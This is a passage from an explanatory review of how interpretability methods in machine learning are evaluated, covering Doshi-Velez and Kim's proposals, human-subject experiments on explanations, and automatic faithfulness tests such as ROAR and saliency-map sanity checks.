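Results conflict in real tests too, sometimes in the opposite direction. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, describe saliency maps that fail a formal check because they look much the same for a trained network as for one that makes random predictions. Yet in experiments, some of the same methods helped people do a task better or faster. Kim and Doshi-Velez concluded that studies with people are needed to find out which aspects of these explanations help people identify faults rather than simply confirm what they expected to see.

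### The questions that connect the tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted each kind of test to inform the others. Studies of real tasks would show what a simplified task has to preserve, and good scores on a proxy would correspond to good results in practice. Then researchers could do most of their work with cheap tests and still have some reason to trust them. Three questions stood in the way:

1. Which proxies are best for which real applications?
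2. Which factors matter when designing a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one?
3. Which factors matter when choosing a proxy for the quality of an explanation?

All three come up in the loan example. The limit of five items was a bad proxy for catching wrong refusals, and the bank learned this only by testing officers. The simplified task failed because it didn't require people to notice mistakes. A better task might show lay people a set of refusals, some with a debt counted twice, and ask them to find the faulty ones. If they did better with itemised lists, the bank could try a different proxy, such as the number of separate facts a reader can check.

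Five years later, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Doshi-Velez co-authored, described the question about simplified tasks as still open. Liao and colleagues propose that researchers first work out what users need from an explanation in a given situation and then design a test for that. For example, people who use an AI system to help make decisions need to know when it is likely to be wrong. Forward simulation doesn't measure this, so the paper suggests asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. A version without people could check whether signs of uncertainty in the explanation match the model's actual uncertainty.

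Liao and colleagues surveyed experts on explainable AI and crowd workers about properties such as faithfulness, compactness and stability (giving consistent explanations for similar cases) to find out which matter in which situations. An engineer debugging a model might insist on faithfulness, while a lay user might give some of it up for a shorter explanation. Liao and colleagues call the surveys a first step. Respondents gave their opinions about what would be useful, and those opinions can be wrong.

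### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to answer the three questions with data. They imagined a large matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would hold a score measuring how well people did the task with that method. For example, one cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped American doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

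Doshi-Velez and Kim would then apply matrix factorisation, a technique used in film recommendation systems. Such a system describes each viewer and each film by a few numbers, which it estimates from existing ratings and uses to predict the missing ones. In the proposed matrix, tasks replace viewers and methods replace films.

A tiny invented matrix is enough to show how this works. The scores are the percentage of a model's errors that people catch:

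| Task | List of features | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers checking refusals | 20 | 40 |
| Moderators checking removed posts | 30 | ? |

With a single shared factor, each task i has one number t, each method j has one number m, and the score is their product:

s(i, j) = t(i) × m(j)

If the loan task is given a 2 and the moderation task a 3, and the feature list a 10 and the past cases a 20, the products match the three filled cells (20, 40 and 30), and the empty cell is 3 × 20 = 60. Other numbers also fit, but they all lead to 60, because past cases worked twice as well as the feature list for loan officers, and with a single factor every row must have the same ratio.

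The prediction fails if the ratio changes between tasks. Perhaps loan officers have half an hour for each application and moderators have ten seconds for each post. Past cases take a while to read, so the moderators might catch only 15% of the errors with them. To describe this, the model needs a second factor:

s(i, j) = t(i) × m(j) − u(i) × v(j)

Here u is time pressure, which is 0 for loan officers and 1 for moderators, and v is how much slow reading lowers the score, which is 0 for the feature list and 45 for past cases. The empty cell becomes 60 − 45 = 15. But the three known scores don't determine the 45. Two factors can fit any four numbers in a two-by-two table, so the fourth score could be anything.

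A matrix with n tasks, p methods and k factors has k(n + p − k) free parameters, and researchers need at least that many filled cells to estimate them. With 20 tasks, 10 methods and 3 factors, that is 3 × 27 = 81 of the 200 cells, and filling each one takes an experiment in a real application.

Small errors in the scores also affect the prediction. If the true score in the top left cell is 25 instead of 20, the one-factor prediction drops from 60 to 48, and if it is 15, the prediction rises to 80. The choice of zero changes the prediction too. Suppose people catch 10% of errors in both tasks with no explanation, and researchers record only the improvement. The known scores become 10, 30 and 20, and the predicted improvement is 60, or 70 on the original scale.

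A completely new task has no scores from which to estimate its factor values, which is one reason it matters what the factors mean. If a factor turned out to track time pressure, a researcher could place a new task on it by asking how long its users have. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected that interpreting the factors would take several rounds of guessing why certain tasks or methods resemble each other and then checking the guess.

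To fill the matrix, they called for repositories of real problems that need human input, similar to the public collections of datasets used to compare learning algorithms. One might contain possible cases of discrimination in lending, where the system has to help a lawyer. Another might contain clinical cases in which the system has the patient's record but lacks some facts that only the clinician can see. The clinical design is clever because it builds into the test the same kind of incompleteness as in the example of the doctor who knew that patients stop taking drug A.

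Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped each repository would come with experts who had agreed to evaluate methods for pay. They thought crowdsourcing tools would solve the technical difficulties. That now looks optimistic, because those tools make it easy to hire many people, but few of them are clinicians or lawyers.

### What the factors might be

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed factors they expected to find in the matrix. They suggested that researchers test these one at a time in cheaper human-grounded experiments, without waiting for the matrix to be built.

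Four of the factors describe tasks. One is whether the user needs a global explanation, which covers the patterns in the whole model, or a local explanation, which covers a single decision. An astronomer studying how galaxies form needs a global explanation, while someone who was refused a loan needs a local one.

Tasks also differ in the area and severity of their incompleteness. The gap may be in the inputs, constraints, costs or the model's internal structure, among other places, and each may call for a different explanation. The gap is less severe when an engineer wants to check a self-driving car against a fixed list of scenarios, such as sensor readings that make it leave the road by 10 centimetres. Checking that the car drives safely in cities is much less well defined, and general curiosity about how such cars make decisions is vaguer still.

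They also listed time constraints and the user's expertise. A nurse must understand an explanation quickly, but a scientist may be happy to spend hours on one. By this measure, preventing medical errors at the bedside may have more in common with moderating social media than with medical research, because nurses and moderators both make quick decisions about single cases. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

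Expertise also affects what counts as one unit of an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call a cognitive chunk. Kim's tutorial illustrated the idea with two strings made of the same eleven letters, "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" and "ICML, UAI, NIPS". A machine learning researcher reads the second string as the names of three conferences, while most other people see eleven separate letters in both.

The factors that describe methods are mostly about these chunks:

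- Their form. A chunk may be a raw feature, a named concept such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases, or a typical example.
- Their number. An example contains far more information than a single feature, so people may not be able to handle as many of them.
- Their structure. An explanation can define a new unit out of simpler ones and then use it, which limits how much a reader has to process at once.
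- How they combine. A relationship is monotone if raising a feature always pushes the prediction the same way (or leaves it unchanged). People may find such relationships, or simple sums, more natural than others.
- Uncertainty and randomness. It is unclear how well people understand an explanation that includes probabilities.

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, call the idea that a few such factors would explain the matrix an interesting hypothesis, and propose a more direct approach. The designer of an explanation method would ask users what kind of explanation they want, rather than infer their needs from a table of scores, and then build it or show that it can't be built. For example, a chemist could use an existing query language for molecules to specify which kinds of structure an explanation may refer to. Naik and Turán expect this to work mainly in forensic,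 medical and scientific applications, where users already have a rough idea of what an explanation should look like. This approach avoids the work of filling in the matrix, but someone would still have to test whether the explanations that users ask for actually help them.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to choose a test that matches their claim. A researcher who claims to help with a particular application should test the method in that application, or at least run an experiment with people on a closely related task. A researcher who claims only to optimise some type of model better, for a given definition of interpretability, can use a functionally-grounded test. They compared choosing a mismatched test to reporting only accuracy in a paper about reliability.

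The rule is reasonable, and it spares many researchers from running experiments with people. It also lets anyone avoid those experiments by claiming less. Researchers might claim only that their models are sparser, and readers might still infer that the models are easier to understand. That inference is justified only if other research has shown that sparsity helps people understand models.

They also asked each paper to report four things:

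1. How is the problem formulation incomplete?
2. Is the evaluation at the level of an application, of general users or of a proxy?
3. Which task factors are relevant?
4. Which method factors does the work explore?

For the loan officers' test of the long explanation, the answers might be that the bank's records contain errors nobody has listed, the evaluation is at the application level, the task is local and experienced officers spend about ten minutes on each case, and the explanation is an unstructured list of up to twelve raw features. Another bank could then see that the result may not apply to its call centre, where new employees have one minute.

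### What became of the plan

Later in 2017, Kim's tutorial renamed the three kinds "application-based", "cognition-based" and "function-based" and ordered them by cost and validity, from function-based tests, which were lowest in both, to application-based tests, which were highest. The tutorial also cut the list of factors to five and moved the user's expertise, now called audience training, from the factors that describe tasks to those that describe methods.

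In 2018 Doshi-Velez and Kim published a revised version as a book chapter, which changed the emphasis more than the substance. It still included a taxonomy of evaluation and recommendations for researchers, but its title mentioned generalization as well as evaluation, and it ended with concrete problems for people new to the field. It also cited work missing from the 2017 paper, including the asthma case and several experiments on how well people understand decision tables, trees and rules. The condition on proxies requires experiments like these.

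Nobody seems to have built the full matrix, or a repository with access to experts. In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed something related, an explicit mapping from explanation methods to the uses they suit. They described their version as incomplete and called on researchers and users to extend it together.

The nearest thing to the repository may be *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which released software for running studies with people. The software includes seven datasets from finance, criminal justice and education, trained models for each, six feature attribution methods and a ready-made web application. Researchers can add their own datasets and methods. It covers only decisions that a person makes with a model's help. It comes with instructions for recruiting participants on the online platform Prolific, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted experts on call.

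Ma and colleagues used the software to test four of the methods on two of the datasets, one about credit applicants and one about criminal defendants. The 371 participants made 20 decisions each, with about 30 people in each group. The methods included LIME and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The percentages of correct decisions for these two methods and the comparison groups were:

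| What participants saw | Credit | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 49.7 | 53.3 |
| Features and prediction | 62.4 | 54.5 |
| The same, with LIME | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| The same, with SHAP | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| *Model without a person* | 67.5 | 59.5 |

These scores provide a small test of the one-factor model. On credit, people with SHAP scored about 1.26 times as high as people with LIME. Applying that ratio to LIME's score of 58.0 on defendants predicts a score of 73 for SHAP. The actual score was 57, no better than LIME's given a standard error of about 2 points.

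The failure is informative because the two tasks are so similar on the factors that Doshi-Velez and Kim listed. Both call for local explanations, and participants saw the same kind of chart in the same web application. Something else must matter, possibly how predictable the outcome is. The model was right about only 59.5% of the defendants, so an explanation could convey much less about the outcome.

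Two tasks are far too few to settle this. A matrix of seven datasets and six methods has 42 cells, and the study filled only 8. Filling the other 34 with groups of the same size would take about a thousand more participants, not counting the comparison groups. Even then, the matrix would hold results from human-grounded tests on old records, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for scores from real applications.

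## Experiments with people on simplified tasks, from 2018

Doshi-Velez and Kim soon ran some of the simplified-task experiments they had called for, with colleagues at Harvard. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly people could check a recommendation against a set of rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to three tasks.

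### Rules about aliens

The rules described what invented aliens like to eat, or which drugs suit them. Nobody has prior beliefs about an alien's diet, so people had to rely on the rules, and each question concerned a different alien so that they couldn't carry over what they had learned. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a rule-learning program. One short example from the 2018 paper, put into full sentences, is:

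1. On a rainy weekend, the alien is sad.
2. Spinach and chocolate both give the alien gas, which it hates.
3. When the alien is sad, it wants either vegetables and candy, or spices.

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the system recommends carrots and chocolate. Will the alien be satisfied? The alien is sad under rule 1, and carrots and chocolate count as vegetables and candy, so the meal fits rule 3. But the chocolate will give the alien gas, so the answer is no.

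This is a verification question. In the simulation task, people had to choose a meal that would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, the researchers changed one fact about the situation and asked people whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change too.

Rule 1 defines a cognitive chunk, "sad". Lage and colleagues varied the number of chunks (one, three or five) and whether the rules used their names or spelled them out. To spell out the chunk here, they would delete rule 1 and begin rule 3 with "on a rainy weekend". They varied the length of the rule set in another experiment, and how often the same condition reappeared in it in a third. They ran all three experiments once with food and once with medicine, for a total of six.

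They recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk for each experiment, 900 altogether, and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
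| One more chunk | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Spelling chunks out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one chunk to five therefore added over 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added less than 10 seconds. Repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect, and length had a significant effect in only one of the two settings (the paper's text names food, but the p-values in its table indicate medicine). Programmers of rule-learning algorithms had worked to keep rules from overlapping, which amounts to reducing repetition. These results suggest they should have focused more on length and new concepts.

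The comparison is slightly biased against chunks, though. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that people needed every chunk to reach the answer, whereas people could skip most of the extra lines in a long rule set.

More surprisingly, people were faster when the rules did not name the chunks. Doshi-Velez and Kim had thought named units might make reading easier, but here people had to look up each name on another line. The names also had little chance to help, because nobody had used these chunks before. A cardiologist doesn't have to look up "heart failure", but using aliens in the experiment excluded prior knowledge, which is the main reason a familiar concept saves effort.

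None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably took longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong. The type of question mattered more. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer over counterfactual questions than over simulation questions, and generally got fewer of them right.

### Apartment prices

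The alien experiments measured whether people could follow an explanation, but participants didn't have to decide whether to trust the system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied both understanding and trust in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. In its simplest version, the model was

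price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and a two-by-two design. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights (the "clear" model) or saw only its prediction (the "black box"). A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

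After ten practice apartments, people worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the prediction shows how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between the prediction and their own estimate shows how closely they followed it.

People who saw the clear two-feature model simulated it best, as advocates of simple models would expect. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none.

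But being able to simulate the model did not make people use it better. People given the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box, although the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $50,000. Following the model would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but the model alone did better still.

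The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. It priced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms at $1.19 million, when the real one had sold for about $650,000. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gave

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

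People who could see the weights corrected this second price less than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts, and people who had no model made the most accurate estimates.

The other three experiments looked for the cause:

- **Second experiment (750 people).** The researchers divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same results.
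- **Third experiment (1,000 people).** Participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model. This time, seeing the weights did no harm.
- **Fourth experiment (800 people).** The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, because that guess might have influenced their final estimate. The harm came back. It went away when a message in red pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

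Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, with people too busy with the weights to notice that the apartment was odd. This fits all four experiments, since making an estimate first would also have made people look at the apartment. But the red message doesn't rule out that people trusted the model too much because they felt they understood it, since a warning might correct that as well. In the first experiment, people did report slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), though the second found no significant difference.

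The researchers had found the model's weak spot by reading its weights, as doctors had found the asthma problem by reading a rule. Transparency helped people who were examining the model and had time to look for faults, but it hurt those using the model on one apartment after another. A test with only users would miss the benefit to examiners.

### Explaining films and incomes

The apartment model was simple enough to print on the screen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested which of five explanation methods help people predict what a model will do when the model is too complex to show this way.

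Hase and Bansal first had to fix a flaw in forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim had described it. Many explanations reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's can include an estimate of the model's output, which readers can repeat without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. People studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so people couldn't do well by simply giving the correct answer.

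In the counterfactual test, people predicted the output for an edited version of each case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two kinds of data: film reviews, which the model labelled positive or negative, and personal records, from which it predicted whether someone earned over $50,000.

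Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% without explanations. Prototype, a method that shows a similar stored case, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. A combination of four explanations did not clearly help in either test.

Even these two results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty will look significant by chance even if no method helps. The margins of error were also wide, mostly 8 to 11 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a method that helps slightly.

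One of their examples shows how a true explanation can fail. The model rated this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. A method called Anchor had explained the original rating with the single word "bittersweet", meaning that similar reviews containing the word are very likely to be rated positive. That explanation doesn't cover reviews without the word. Given the various methods' explanations, 7 of 13 people correctly predicted the new rating, about as many as would by guessing.

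Hase and Bansal also had people rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted who would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is also a problem for binary forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations.

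### What people learn from saliency maps

Been Kim helped run an early test of saliency maps for the paper that introduced TCAV, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often a random word. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption.

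Fifty crowd workers then looked at saliency maps from these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

TCAV's own scores closely matched the truth, but the researchers made that comparison themselves. The experiment is good evidence that people misread these maps, but it did not test whether they would read TCAV scores correctly, because the crowd workers never saw those scores.

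Saliency maps can produce better results than this. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to test six attribution methods on three image problems, and analysed data from about 240 people for each problem. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions, usually with maps, then predicted the model's output on seven new images without maps. Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each method because they thought Hase and Bansal's participants might have improved simply through practice.

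They scored each method by dividing people's accuracy after training with its maps by the accuracy of people who had trained without any:

utility = accuracy with maps / accuracy without maps

A score above 1 means the maps helped. The results depended heavily on the problem:

| Problem | Highest utility | Methods significantly better than no map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
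| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |

The first problem copied the husky experiment in the LIME paper. By the final round, people who had trained with maps from one method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for people without maps. This supports the original LIME result with a proper comparison group. In the fox problem, the model was wrong about half of the images, and no method helped people work out which ones.

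Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which parts of an image the model relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. Highlighting the snow is enough to show what the husky classifier uses. If a model relies on the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still needs to know which features of the ears matter. In support of this idea, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked alike. But the study used only three problems, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

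*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could notice when a model was wrong, which is different from predicting its output. It ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Most used photographs of birds, because few people can name the species themselves. Of the four explanation methods tested, two produced heat maps and two compared parts of the photograph with parts of training images.

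In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions about birds, depending on the explanation method. Sunnie Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and warn that explanations can create unwarranted trust. They may be right, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

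The other task is more informative. People saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations were therefore useful only when people could simply have accepted the model's answer.

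People still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were at least 6 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 11 points for a high-risk one.

Testing such different methods on crowd workers required drastic simplification. ProtoTree, one of the methods, sorts birds with a tree of 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the main study let people make only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE also hid the scores that such models use to decide, and that people's ratings of vague qualities vary too much to be reliable. The first objection is serious. If lay people can use an explanation only after researchers have removed most of it, their results may be weak evidence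 about the original. But the need to remove so much is also a sign that the original was not very interpretable, at least to lay people.

### Whether simplified tasks predict real decisions

Human-grounded evaluation is worth doing mainly if its results carry over to real use. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using nearly the same explanations in a simplified task and in a decision-making task.

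Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right three quarters of the time. Its explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each person saw both types of explanation.

In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 had the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

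| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's decision* | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| *Judging the meal* | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

A researcher who ran only the simplified task would have concluded that the two types of explanation worked equally well and that people preferred the one that showed similar meals. When people made the decisions themselves, they preferred the other type, even though seeing similar meals was much better at helping them overrule a mistaken AI. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

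They think effort explains the difference. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but when judging a meal they can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. This is only weak evidence, because the group was so small and mostly graduate students.

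Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by always agreeing with it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to tell in advance when explanations will help. It re-examines two earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy at spotting deceptive texts in the first experiment, but explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative in the second.

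The analysis compares the best possible score from people's unaided answers with the best possible score from those answers plus the explanation. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the two scores were almost the same, because the explanations contained little that people hadn't already taken into account. This makes sense, since most readers can tell whether a review is positive but few can tell whether it is honest. A researcher could run a small pilot without explanations, make the same calculation, and drop any explanation that adds nothing. Even when an explanation adds information, people may not use it, as the apartment experiments showed.

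People's own impressions are a poor substitute for either kind of test. Buçinca's and Hase and Bansal's results support this, as does *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey by Rong, Leemann and colleagues of 97 papers with user studies. In these studies, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did when researchers tested their understanding.

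The case against simplified tasks is less complete. Buçinca and colleagues compared only two explanations, and their "actual" task still had crowd workers judge photographs of food, with nothing at stake. To find out whether forward simulation is a good stand-in for, say, a radiologist's work, researchers would have to test a range of explanations on both tasks and check whether they rank in the same order. None of these experiments did that. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that this is difficult partly because people's results on a real task also depend on what they already know, so the participants need similar knowledge.

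These experiments also tend to give people little practice. Most took a few minutes, whereas a loan officer may use the same system for years and learn where it tends to go wrong. Few studies even tell people how well they are doing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, includes ten studies that gave feedback during the main task, and only four of those tested explanations.

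## Automatic measures of explanation quality, from 2018

Each of these experiments needed dozens or hundreds of people, but a researcher developing an explanation method may want to compare twenty versions in a day. Functionally-grounded evaluation, the third kind of test in Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy, makes that possible because a computer does the scoring. From 2018, researchers also began to test the scores and the explanation methods more systematically. Been Kim co-authored three of these studies.

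### Size, stability and deletion

The simplest scores measure size. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation's sparsity as the number of features that change, with lower numbers supposedly better. If a refused loan applicant would need only to pay off $3,000 of debt to be approved, the sparsity is 1. If they would also need another year in the same job, it is 2. Sparsity ignores the size of each change, so paying off $300,000 would also count as 1. Another score, proximity, adds up the sizes of the changes. Neither score measures whether the applicant can make them.

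Stability scores compare the explanations of similar cases. A researcher changes the input so slightly that the model's output stays the same, then measures how much the explanation changes. A method can get a perfect score without reflecting how the model works, for example by always highlighting the centre of the image.

Stability also depends on the choice of explanation method. *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) compares three networks for chest X-rays, each with an AUC above 0.99. With one attribution method, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps. With a related method, its stability score fell by 17% and another network ranked first.

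Deletion scores are a more direct measure of faithfulness. If an explanation marks certain words as important, deleting them should change the model's output. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer, and xₖ the input after someone deletes the k highest-ranked words. One common score is the average drop over the first K deletions:

D = average of f(x) − f(xₖ) for k = 1, …, K

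Suppose a model gives the review "a slow start but a wonderful ending" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Explanation A ranks "wonderful" first and "but" second. Without "wonderful" the probability is 0.40, and without both words it is 0.30. Explanation B ranks "ending" first and "wonderful" second, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.36. With K = 2, the scores are

A: (0.50 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.55

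B: (0.02 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.28

so A is the more faithful explanation by this measure. Researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping only the highest-ranked words and checking that the output barely changes.

The phrase "a slow start a ending" is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the probability may have dropped because the text is strange, not because the missing words mattered.

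### Deleting pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this problem can be. They used a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photographs, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

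Their solution was ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five networks from scratch on the result. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. For comparison, they did the same with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the trained network.

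A small artificial dataset shows what retraining adds. Only 4 of its 16 features were informative, and the researchers deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. When they deleted features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking, but when they retrained, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

On collections of photographs of birds, food and everyday objects, three popular methods did no better than the random ranking, and usually worse:

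- The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- Guided Backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero while working back through the network.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, also did worse than the random ranking. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did much better than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these changes helped so much.

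ROAR also has weaknesses. The retrained network is not the one that the map was meant to explain. If two features carry the same information, deleting one may not lower accuracy even if the original network relied on it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network extra clues, so a hole shaped like a bird may be enough to identify a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the maps are. Part of the two winning methods' advantage may therefore come from removing pixels in clumps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while others removed scattered pixels, which a network can often guess from their neighbours.

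### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps for the same images before and after. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled image labels until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not be explaining the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

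The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. The resemblance may be why people found them convincing, since a bird's outline seems to explain why a network labeled an image "bird".

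In the Integrated Gradients picture, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the scores' positive and negative signs no longer matched the original. A calculation that included the signs would detect the change, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it and a random network's map may too. The similarity between the maps therefore does not count against the method. They built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because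 it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected that the measurement rewards noise. Two maps of pure noise don't resemble each other, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which probably helped them pass the sanity checks.

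Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the later layers do, and a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

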